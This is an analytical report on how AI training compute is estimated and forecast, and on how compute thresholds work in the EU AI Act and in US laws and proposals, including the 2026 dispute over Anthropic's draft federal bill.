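Epoch AI tested its growth range of 4 to 5 times a year by extrapolating from GPT-3. The extrapolation gave a largest training run of 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This match is weak evidence for the range because the GPT-4 estimate is graded Speculative, which allows for an error of a factor of about 31 either way. Any growth rate between about 1.3 and 15 times a year would have fitted.

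xAI's Grok 4 provides a somewhat better test, because xAI released it in July 2025, after Epoch AI had published the range. For that month, the same extrapolation gives between about 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though this too is an outsider's estimate.

Forecasters can also make errors by confusing the growth rates of different quantities. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, states that training compute grows fivefold a year and also that it doubles every nine months. Doubling every nine months means growing only about 2.5 times a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the computing power of newly sold chips. After five years, forecasts based on the two rates would differ by a factor of about 31.

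### From errors in compute to errors in dates

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the largest training run will pass a certain size, and growth is fivefold a year. If her estimate of today's record is three times too low, the crossing will come earlier than she predicts by

ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years

or about eight months. That is a small error for a forecast that looks a decade ahead, but a large one for a regulator preparing for next year's models.

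An error in the growth rate can have a similar effect. A 1,000-fold increase takes 4.3 years if compute grows fivefold each year and 5.0 years if it grows fourfold, again a difference of about eight months. The difference is less than three months for a tenfold increase and almost seventeen months for a millionfold increase.

Errors in individual estimates partly cancel when the forecaster fits a trend. Suppose she has n models, evenly distributed over T years, and each estimate has an independent 90% interval of a factor f either way. The 90% interval for the growth rate is then a factor of about

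exp(ln f × √12 / (T√n))

either way. With 30 models over five years and threefold errors, this factor is 1.15. If the true growth rate is 5, her estimate should fall between about 4.4 and 5.7. If every estimate had GPT-4's confidence grade, the range would be about 3.2 to 7.7. Real ranges are wider because models also differ in size for reasons unrelated to measurement.

But the errors are rarely independent, because analysts use the same assumptions for many models. If they assume 40% utilisation for every run and the truth is 30%, all the estimates are a third too high. This raises the whole trend line but doesn't change the estimated growth rate.

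A bias that changes over time is more harmful than a constant one because it distorts the estimated growth rate. Suppose the estimates include all the relevant compute in 2020 but only half of it in 2025, because developers have moved work into generating data or training models they discard. If compute actually grew 5.7 times a year, the estimates would show growth of about 5 times a year. More data points wouldn't help, since each would miss the same kinds of work.

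Recent changes in the trend are also hard to detect. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. A forecaster could not tell from that sample whether the growth rate had fallen sharply or more than doubled.

### Whether the growth can continue

Even a perfectly measured trend may not last. Soon after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of the time used hardware costing a few million dollars. If a run used $5 million of hardware and that amount grew tenfold a year, the hardware would cost $500 billion after five years if chip prices did not fall. OpenAI put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. It claimed only that it would be a mistake to be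 confident that growth would stop in the short term.

Spending has grown quickly, but more slowly than compute. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models, based on depreciation, had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Epoch AI's 2026 figures are 3.5-fold a year for training costs and 1.49-fold a year for computing performance per dollar. Multiplying the two implies that compute grew 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured 5-fold. The performance-per-dollar figure covers only the period since 2023, so the match may be partly luck.

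Chip production is growing more slowly than training runs. If runs grow fivefold a year and the supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. That share starts low. Twenty million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their 16-bit peak could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, and Grok 4's training took about 0.2% of that.

A whole company's compute has less room to grow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking over everyone else's chips would increase their total at most fivefold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chip production must grow faster to sustain such rates for many years, and Epoch AI notes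 that investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Developers have also made training runs larger by running them for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If training time stopped growing and nothing replaced it, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. After five years, the largest run would be about a fifth of the size expected from the old trend. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, so a forecaster needs to know how much each source has contributed to growth.

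### Algorithmic progress as a residual

When forecasters convert compute into capability, they usually account for both larger training runs and better algorithms by using effective compute, a measure that combines the two. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives the example of a new model that uses twice as much compute as an older one. The new model's algorithms could also match the older model's performance with half the compute, so its effective compute is four times as high.

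Nobody can read the algorithmic part off a meter. Researchers estimate how much effective compute has grown from the models' performance, and then divide by the growth in measured compute:

algorithmic gain = growth in effective compute / growth in measured compute

Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that measured labour and capital don't explain. In both cases, the unexplained part includes whatever the measurements miss.

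Suppose performance suggests that effective compute rose 15-fold in a year, while outsiders estimate that training compute rose fivefold. They would conclude that algorithms became three times as efficient. But if the developer also used much more compute to generate training data than the year before, and compute actually rose 7.5-fold, algorithms became only twice as efficient. The outsiders would have mistaken the uncounted compute for algorithmic progress. An undercount by the same proportion every year would not cause this error, because it would cancel out of the growth rate.

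The result also depends on what counts as equal performance. According to METR, earlier studies mostly compared how well models predicted text, which misses improvements from post-training, such as reasoning. Epoch AI points out that the choice of target score also matters. If the target is easy, better algorithms seem to contribute little, because early models can reach it by using more compute. If it is hard, algorithms seem to explain almost everything, because an early model might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

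The first measurements of algorithmic efficiency varied widely between tasks. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image classification fell 44-fold in seven years, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It also found that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a translation system from three years earlier, and that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with 8 times less.

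The most cited estimate for language models, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold by Gundlach and colleagues. The three figures do not confirm a single number, because Gundlach and colleagues started from the falling price of using open models, and Amodei was guessing about the present.

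*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and estimates a rate of about sixfold a year. As a check, the paper looks directly for models that match an earlier model's score with less compute. It also groups models whose training compute is within a factor of √2 of a reference level and measures how much their scores improve over time.

The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. It estimates how quickly later developers can reproduce an existing capability by fitting a line through the models that use training compute most efficiently.

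| Algorithmic gain per year | What it measures | Effective growth per year, if compute grows 5× | Time to a 1,000× increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | Pre-training compute for a given level of text prediction | 15× | 2.6 years |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | Training compute for a given combined benchmark score | 30× | 2.0 years |
| 16× (MIRI, low) | Training compute to catch up, including post-training gains | 80× | 1.6 years |
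| 60× (MIRI, high) | The same | 300× | 1.2 years |

The choice among these estimates moves the date by up to sixteen months. With the threefold estimate, varying growth in training compute across Epoch AI's whole interval, from 4 to 6 times a year, moves the date by only about five months. But MIRI's figures shouldn't be used to forecast the leading models, because a developer who is catching up can copy others, while the leader can't. It is fairer to compare the threefold and sixfold estimates, and the choice between them still moves the date by about six months.

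Distilling another company's model can also make catch-up progress look like better algorithms. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation. If MiniMax trained on them, a measure of its training compute would leave out the compute used for Claude, and the benefit would look like an algorithmic gain.

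Epoch AI suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data quality, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. When developers use models to write or filter training data, part of the improvement comes from compute that the compute totals leave out.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some innovations save more compute in larger runs, so efficiency would rise each year as developers scaled up, even without new ideas. In the extreme case, where larger runs explain the whole threefold annual gain, efficiency triples whenever compute grows 4.1-fold, the paper's annual growth rate for notable models. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the algorithmic gain would fall to about twofold, and effective compute would grow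 about 5-fold a year. A forecaster who treated compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent would still predict 7.5-fold.

### What the final run leaves out

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how a trend in final training runs can mislead. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI got more from post-training but was under pressure to release, so it didn't take the time to scale post-training further on a larger model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline.

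Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though its final training run used less. A forecaster who looked only at final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling down.

Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute budget went to the final training runs of released models. It started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the research and development total to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs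 cost about $500 million, based on the models OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. The rest of the budget paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released.

Epoch AI's inputs are rough. For GPT-4.5, the largest item, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the research and development budget, so the finding that most of the money went elsewhere doesn't depend on precise figures. The spending reports are less certain, because they come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter.

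Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is particularly uncertain. Companies that follow the leader may need fewer experiments, but three companies are too few to confirm this.

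These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations could differ. Experiments usually have lower utilisation than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs or while staff fix errors. If final runs take 10% of spending at 40% utilisation and everything else runs at 20%, final runs account for about 18% of operations.

Forecasting how fast AI could automate research also requires estimating how developers divide their compute among uses. The *Compute Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario assumes 40% utilisation and projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and 5 to 10% for running its AI researchers. Using 10% instead of 5% would double the number of AI researchers the company could run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides outside estimates of how the largest developers divide their compute,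 which forecasters can compare with such assumptions.

Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of how many AI agents the chips can run. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with tools) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Memory and networking, which H100-equivalents leave out, probably explain much of the gap. If both rates continued for a second year, a forecast based on arithmetic speed alone would understate the two-year growth in agent capacity by a factor of about three. Epoch AI still thinks a shortage of agent capacity is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts.

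### Forecasts that need no FLOP count

Forecasters can avoid many errors in compute estimates by measuring what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon, for example, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Measuring it doesn't require knowing how many operations were used to train the model. According to Globaia's summary, the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

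Epoch AI likewise used only capability measures to test whether progress had accelerated. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures, including METR's time horizon. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

Forecasters also use revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In an argument published by METR, Thomas Kwa used this figure and standard economic assumptions to infer that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

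Measures of AI's effect on productivity and of time horizons also have serious errors. METR (2026) called the data from its new experiment on programmers' productivity unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so the measured speed-up would be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it had trouble timing developers who ran several agents at once. Time-horizon measurements have also reached a limit, since METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

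The most influential recent example is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Globaia reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. At those two rates, progress that used to take three years would take 2.3 years or one year, a difference of sixteen months. That is twice the effect of a threefold error in the compute of today's largest run. The speed-up also depends on the choice of models, because adding other companies' models to the benchmark trend lowers it to 1.4 times.

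The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, put METR's result into its forecasting model. The update's six authors all now expect an AI in 2027 that can do all of an AI company's coding and matches its best researchers in judging what to work on. The faster progress that changed their forecast can be observed without counting FLOP, but compute data still helps explain it. Benjamin Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat.

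METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Globaia cites three writers at the publication Scheme who would expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027 if one larger run had caused the jump.

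## Compute thresholds in law

The EU's compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while the two American state laws use 10²⁶. A developer's legal duties depend on whether its model crosses the threshold. If the model will be close, the developer usually has to judge this before training is over, whereas a forecaster who misjudges the size of a training run can correct the trend line later.

### From forecast to notification

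Under the EU's AI Act, a developer starts by predicting a model's total training compute. According to a recital of the Act, companies can know before training ends whether a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP because they reserve chips long before a large run. The prediction has to include the compute used for the generated data and reinforcement-learning attempts that the Commission's guidelines count. The hypothetical model discussed earlier took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train but 1.12 × 10²⁵ in total under those guidelines, so its developer would have to account for post-training to predict that the model would cross the threshold.

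The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since plans change, it needs a running total of its training compute. Suppose it plans a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, does not notify the Commission, and decides halfway through to extend the run by 15%. The new total of 1.035 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the threshold, so the two weeks start on the day of the decision. The developer must also keep technical documentation that states the compute and time used for training, which the Commission can ask to see.

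A model above the threshold counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act classifies a model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A developer can therefore argue in its notification that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its benchmark results or number of users. It can use either route to correct a classification that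 relied on a bad compute figure.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the original model poses systemic risk.

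This rule probably misses some important modifications. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1-Zero greatly improved the base model's performance in mathematics with only about a fifth of the compute used for pre-training. Another company could train DeepSeek's base model the same way and stay well below the one-third threshold. The 15% limit that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend would cover such a modification.

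The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It doesn't appear to have done so. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate inference, still lists the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as in force in September 2026.

### American laws and proposals

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. After President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, California and New York passed laws with the same general threshold of 10²⁶.

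Two federal proposals followed in 2026. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also meet a company-size test. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

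| Rule | Status | Training compute above | Size of company | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | No test | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | No test | Notify, share safety test results |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year, for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
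| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or research and development spending above $1 billion a year | Test, publish risk reports, engage an outside evaluator |

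The FRONTIER Act also has a higher tier for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Government-licensed organisations would assess whether those companies' safety measures are adequate.

California added its revenue test to protect start-ups. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes an amendment that set the threshold at $100 million a year. A later Assembly analysis lists raising that figure among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, and the final law uses $500 million. New York's legislature first based its test on a developer's compute spending, but amendments agreed with the governor replaced this with a revenue test like California's.

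The proposals differ on how the thresholds could change. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official at the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, yet these are a reason to lower a compute threshold, since they let a training run reach the same capability with less compute. Anthropic proposes a review at least once a year. It says the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

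Applying the rules to five invented developers shows how much depends on the company tests.

| Invented developer (yearly figures) | EU AI Act | SB 53's fullest duties | FRONTIER Act's framework and audit | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader: 10²⁷ FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion research spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $20 million revenue, $100 million research spending | Yes | No | No | No |
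| Laboratory with a free model: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion research spending | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Established software company: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $2 billion AI revenue, $1.5 billion research spending | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Company that distils other companies' models: 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $600 million revenue, $300 million research spending | Only if the Commission designates its model | No | No | No |

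A laboratory that offers its model for free and earns little revenue would avoid the FRONTIER Act's main duties even if it did a very large training run, because the bill applies them only to developers that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Anthropic's proposal would cover the same laboratory based on its spending alone.

### When an error changes the outcome

If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which just includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is about an 8% chance that the model is above the threshold. For a reported figure of 9.5 × 10²⁴, the chance would be about 41%.

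A 30% error can change whether a model is classified as above the threshold only if its reported total is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year would pass through that range in less than five months. Most developers would therefore have at most one or two models whose classification was uncertain before their new models were clearly above the threshold.

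None of the well-known models in the next table is close enough to either threshold for a 30% error to matter.

| Model | Estimate in FLOP | Error needed to cross 10²⁵ | Error needed to cross 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Estimate 3 times too low | Estimate 30 times too low |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Estimate 2 times too high | Estimate 5 times too low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Estimate 3.8 times too high | Estimate 2.6 times too low |
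| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate 50 times too high | Estimate 5 times too high |

Outsiders' errors can be much larger. Epoch AI allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in its estimate for GPT-4, so it is uncertain whether that model exceeds either threshold. If the estimate for Grok 4 were too high by the same factor, the model would still be above 10²⁵ FLOP, but not above 10²⁶.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, including between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its median for the lower threshold is 165, and the middle of the range for the higher one is about 82, which leaves about 83 models between the two. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only nine or ten will exceed the EU's threshold by less than 30%, but about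 40 will use less than three times the threshold.

So errors in developers' own compute figures should affect few models. But even outside estimates accurate to within a factor of three would leave in doubt the status of about a quarter of the models above the threshold and many just below it. A regulator that relied on public databases to find missing notifications would often be unable to tell whether a model required one.

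If a threshold wrongly covers a model, the developer pays for unnecessary tests and paperwork. If it wrongly excludes a dangerous model, nobody has to test the model or report incidents. The European Commission can correct this second mistake by designating the model. California officials can only recommend that the legislature change the law's definitions.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Regulators can't examine every model closely, so they need a simple way to find the few that need close examination. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a developer can calculate the total before anyone uses the model. Capability tests give more direct evidence of danger, but nobody can run them until a model exists, and the results depend on the tester's skill. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to decide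 which models to examine, and would choose safeguards based on the test results.

Proponents of compute thresholds also value compute because it tracks cost, so a high threshold excludes hobbyists and most academics. At $2 per GPU-hour, with H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit throughput, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million.

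The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too weak and changes too quickly to base a law on. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 language model that much smaller models overtook within a year, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. By the 6ND formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the small Llama took 7.2 × 10²³, about a fifth as much.

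Defenders of thresholds can reply that the number is adjustable and that the most capable models of any year will probably still be among those trained with the most compute. This makes thresholds suitable for finding the leading models, but poorly suited to finding every model above a fixed level of danger. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP set in 2023 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ by 2026 to cover the same capability. A training run of that size costs about half a million dollars, so the threshold would no longer select only a few models.

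Hooker also objects that thresholds ignore what happens after training. Ansari develops this point and finds that the EU, US and British rules all leave out inference. He suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration that he hasn't measured. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for initial screening, a view close to Heim and Koessler's, but he would add rules for deployed models.

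A threshold may also change what developers do. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, accepts for the sake of argument that regulators need bright lines, but warns that they should consider how a chosen metric affects the technology's development. A developer just below a training threshold has a reason to seek its next improvement through inference, which doesn't count toward the threshold.

Hooker prefers a threshold that changes as the field develops to a fixed one, and would combine it with other indicators of risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date would capture about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep rising. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, and outsiders' estimates of it can be badly wrong.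 Developers would also find it harder to predict whether a planned model would be covered, because a competitor's run could raise the threshold while they were training.

Much of this disagreement is about what the thresholds are for. Compute works reasonably well for choosing which of the leading companies' models to test first, and Hooker's examples of small models overtaking older large ones don't undermine that use. They do show that a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe. Exempting models below the threshold is therefore harder to defend than giving extra scrutiny to those above it, particularly when the exempted models are distilled or rely on a lot of inference.

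### Regulating the company

Some critics of compute thresholds would regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fullest case in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They proposed covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Many of the risks they worry about come from how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release, and a rule that applies only to particular models handles these risks badly.

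A spending test also avoids having to decide which computation belongs to which model, because a company's total includes experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Together, these took most of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Anthropic once favoured tests of this kind. Its July 2025 proposal covered companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

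The main objection to a threshold based on AI spending is that a company can spend a lot on AI without building anything dangerous. A carmaker might spend $1 billion a year on driver assistance. Anthropic's later framework and the FRONTIER Act deal with this by covering only large companies that also have a large training run. This excludes the carmaker, but it also excludes any developer that fails either test. A small company with a capable distilled model could fail both. Advocates of the combined test have no good answer to that case except that such companies will usually be behind the leaders.

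Financial thresholds have measurement problems too. Anthropic's test uses "AI-derived revenue", but if a search engine adds AI answers to its results page, nobody can say exactly how much of the advertising revenue comes from AI. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by using a company's gross revenue. It also counts development spending however the company accounts for it, and includes affiliates, which makes it harder to hide spending in a subsidiary. But its definition of development spending includes security and evaluation, so a company near the threshold could cross it by spending more on either.

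### The dispute over 10²⁵ in the US

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that independent organisations should test every model above "a threshold of compute", much as regulators test aircraft. The company's framework set that threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California's law. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill in 2025, it called 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

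In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its threshold on X the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

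Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 100 times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He argued that developers of much weaker systems would have to follow rules designed for the most advanced ones. Many compliance costs are fixed, so large companies could absorb them more easily than smaller rivals, and a safety law meant to restrain large companies could protect them from competition.

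GPT-4 probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in 2023. A training run of that size now costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. If computing performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the cost will fall to about $4 million in three years.

But under Anthropic's framework, a start-up with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending would be exempt however large its training run. EconoTimes doesn't mention this test, and it is unclear whether the draft bill kept it. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the test as part of the June framework but doesn't say whether it is in the bill. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, calling the draft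 a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, which suggests the bill kept the test. If it didn't, Sacks's objection is much stronger.

If the size test remains, the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ mainly affects large companies that train medium-sized models, like the established software company in the table of invented developers. It would affect start-ups only once they outgrew the size limits, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually".

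Anthropic's supporters can also reply that distance from the frontier is the wrong test of danger, because a model far behind the leaders could still help someone build a biological weapon. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in November 2026 achieves about as much as one of 5.6 × 10²⁶ would have in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic says its thresholds reflect its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, but it doesn't give its evidence in the framework. Test results for recent models trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would do more to settle the dispute than comparisons with the largest run.

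Safety advocates attacked the same draft for the opposite reason. They considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

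Anthropic's draft has a lower threshold and would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act, but it would make each one harder to block, so the lower threshold doesn't make it the stricter proposal. A company with a model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have duties only under Anthropic's draft, while a company with a model at 10²⁷ FLOP would probably face tougher oversight under the FRONTIER Act.

Congress has not settled the question. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form AI legislation would take. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often been significant obstacles to legislation.

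### Who checks the figures

Regulators mostly depend on developers to decide for themselves whether a threshold applies. The Commission has the legal power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company that supplies incorrect information. But there is no public sign that it, or any other regulator, has recalculated a developer's total training compute. The chip-hours and token counts needed to do so are usually in the developer's own records.

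The American proposals would have outsiders review safety and risk rather than compute figures. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would test whether a company follows its own safety framework. The evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would see unredacted risk reports and have access to the most capable models, so that they could judge the company's account of the risks. Their listed tasks do not include recalculating training compute, and they would have to keep a model's size and cost confidential.

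Penalties for false statements and whistleblower protections provide an indirect check, because a large run involves many employees and a false total would be hard to hide from all of them. They are less useful against an honest mistake or a favourable reading of the counting rules. Outside evaluations also begin only once a company is covered. A developer that wrongly puts its largest model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have no duty under Anthropic's framework to undergo an outside evaluation, which might otherwise find the error.

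## Monitoring through cloud providers and chip sales

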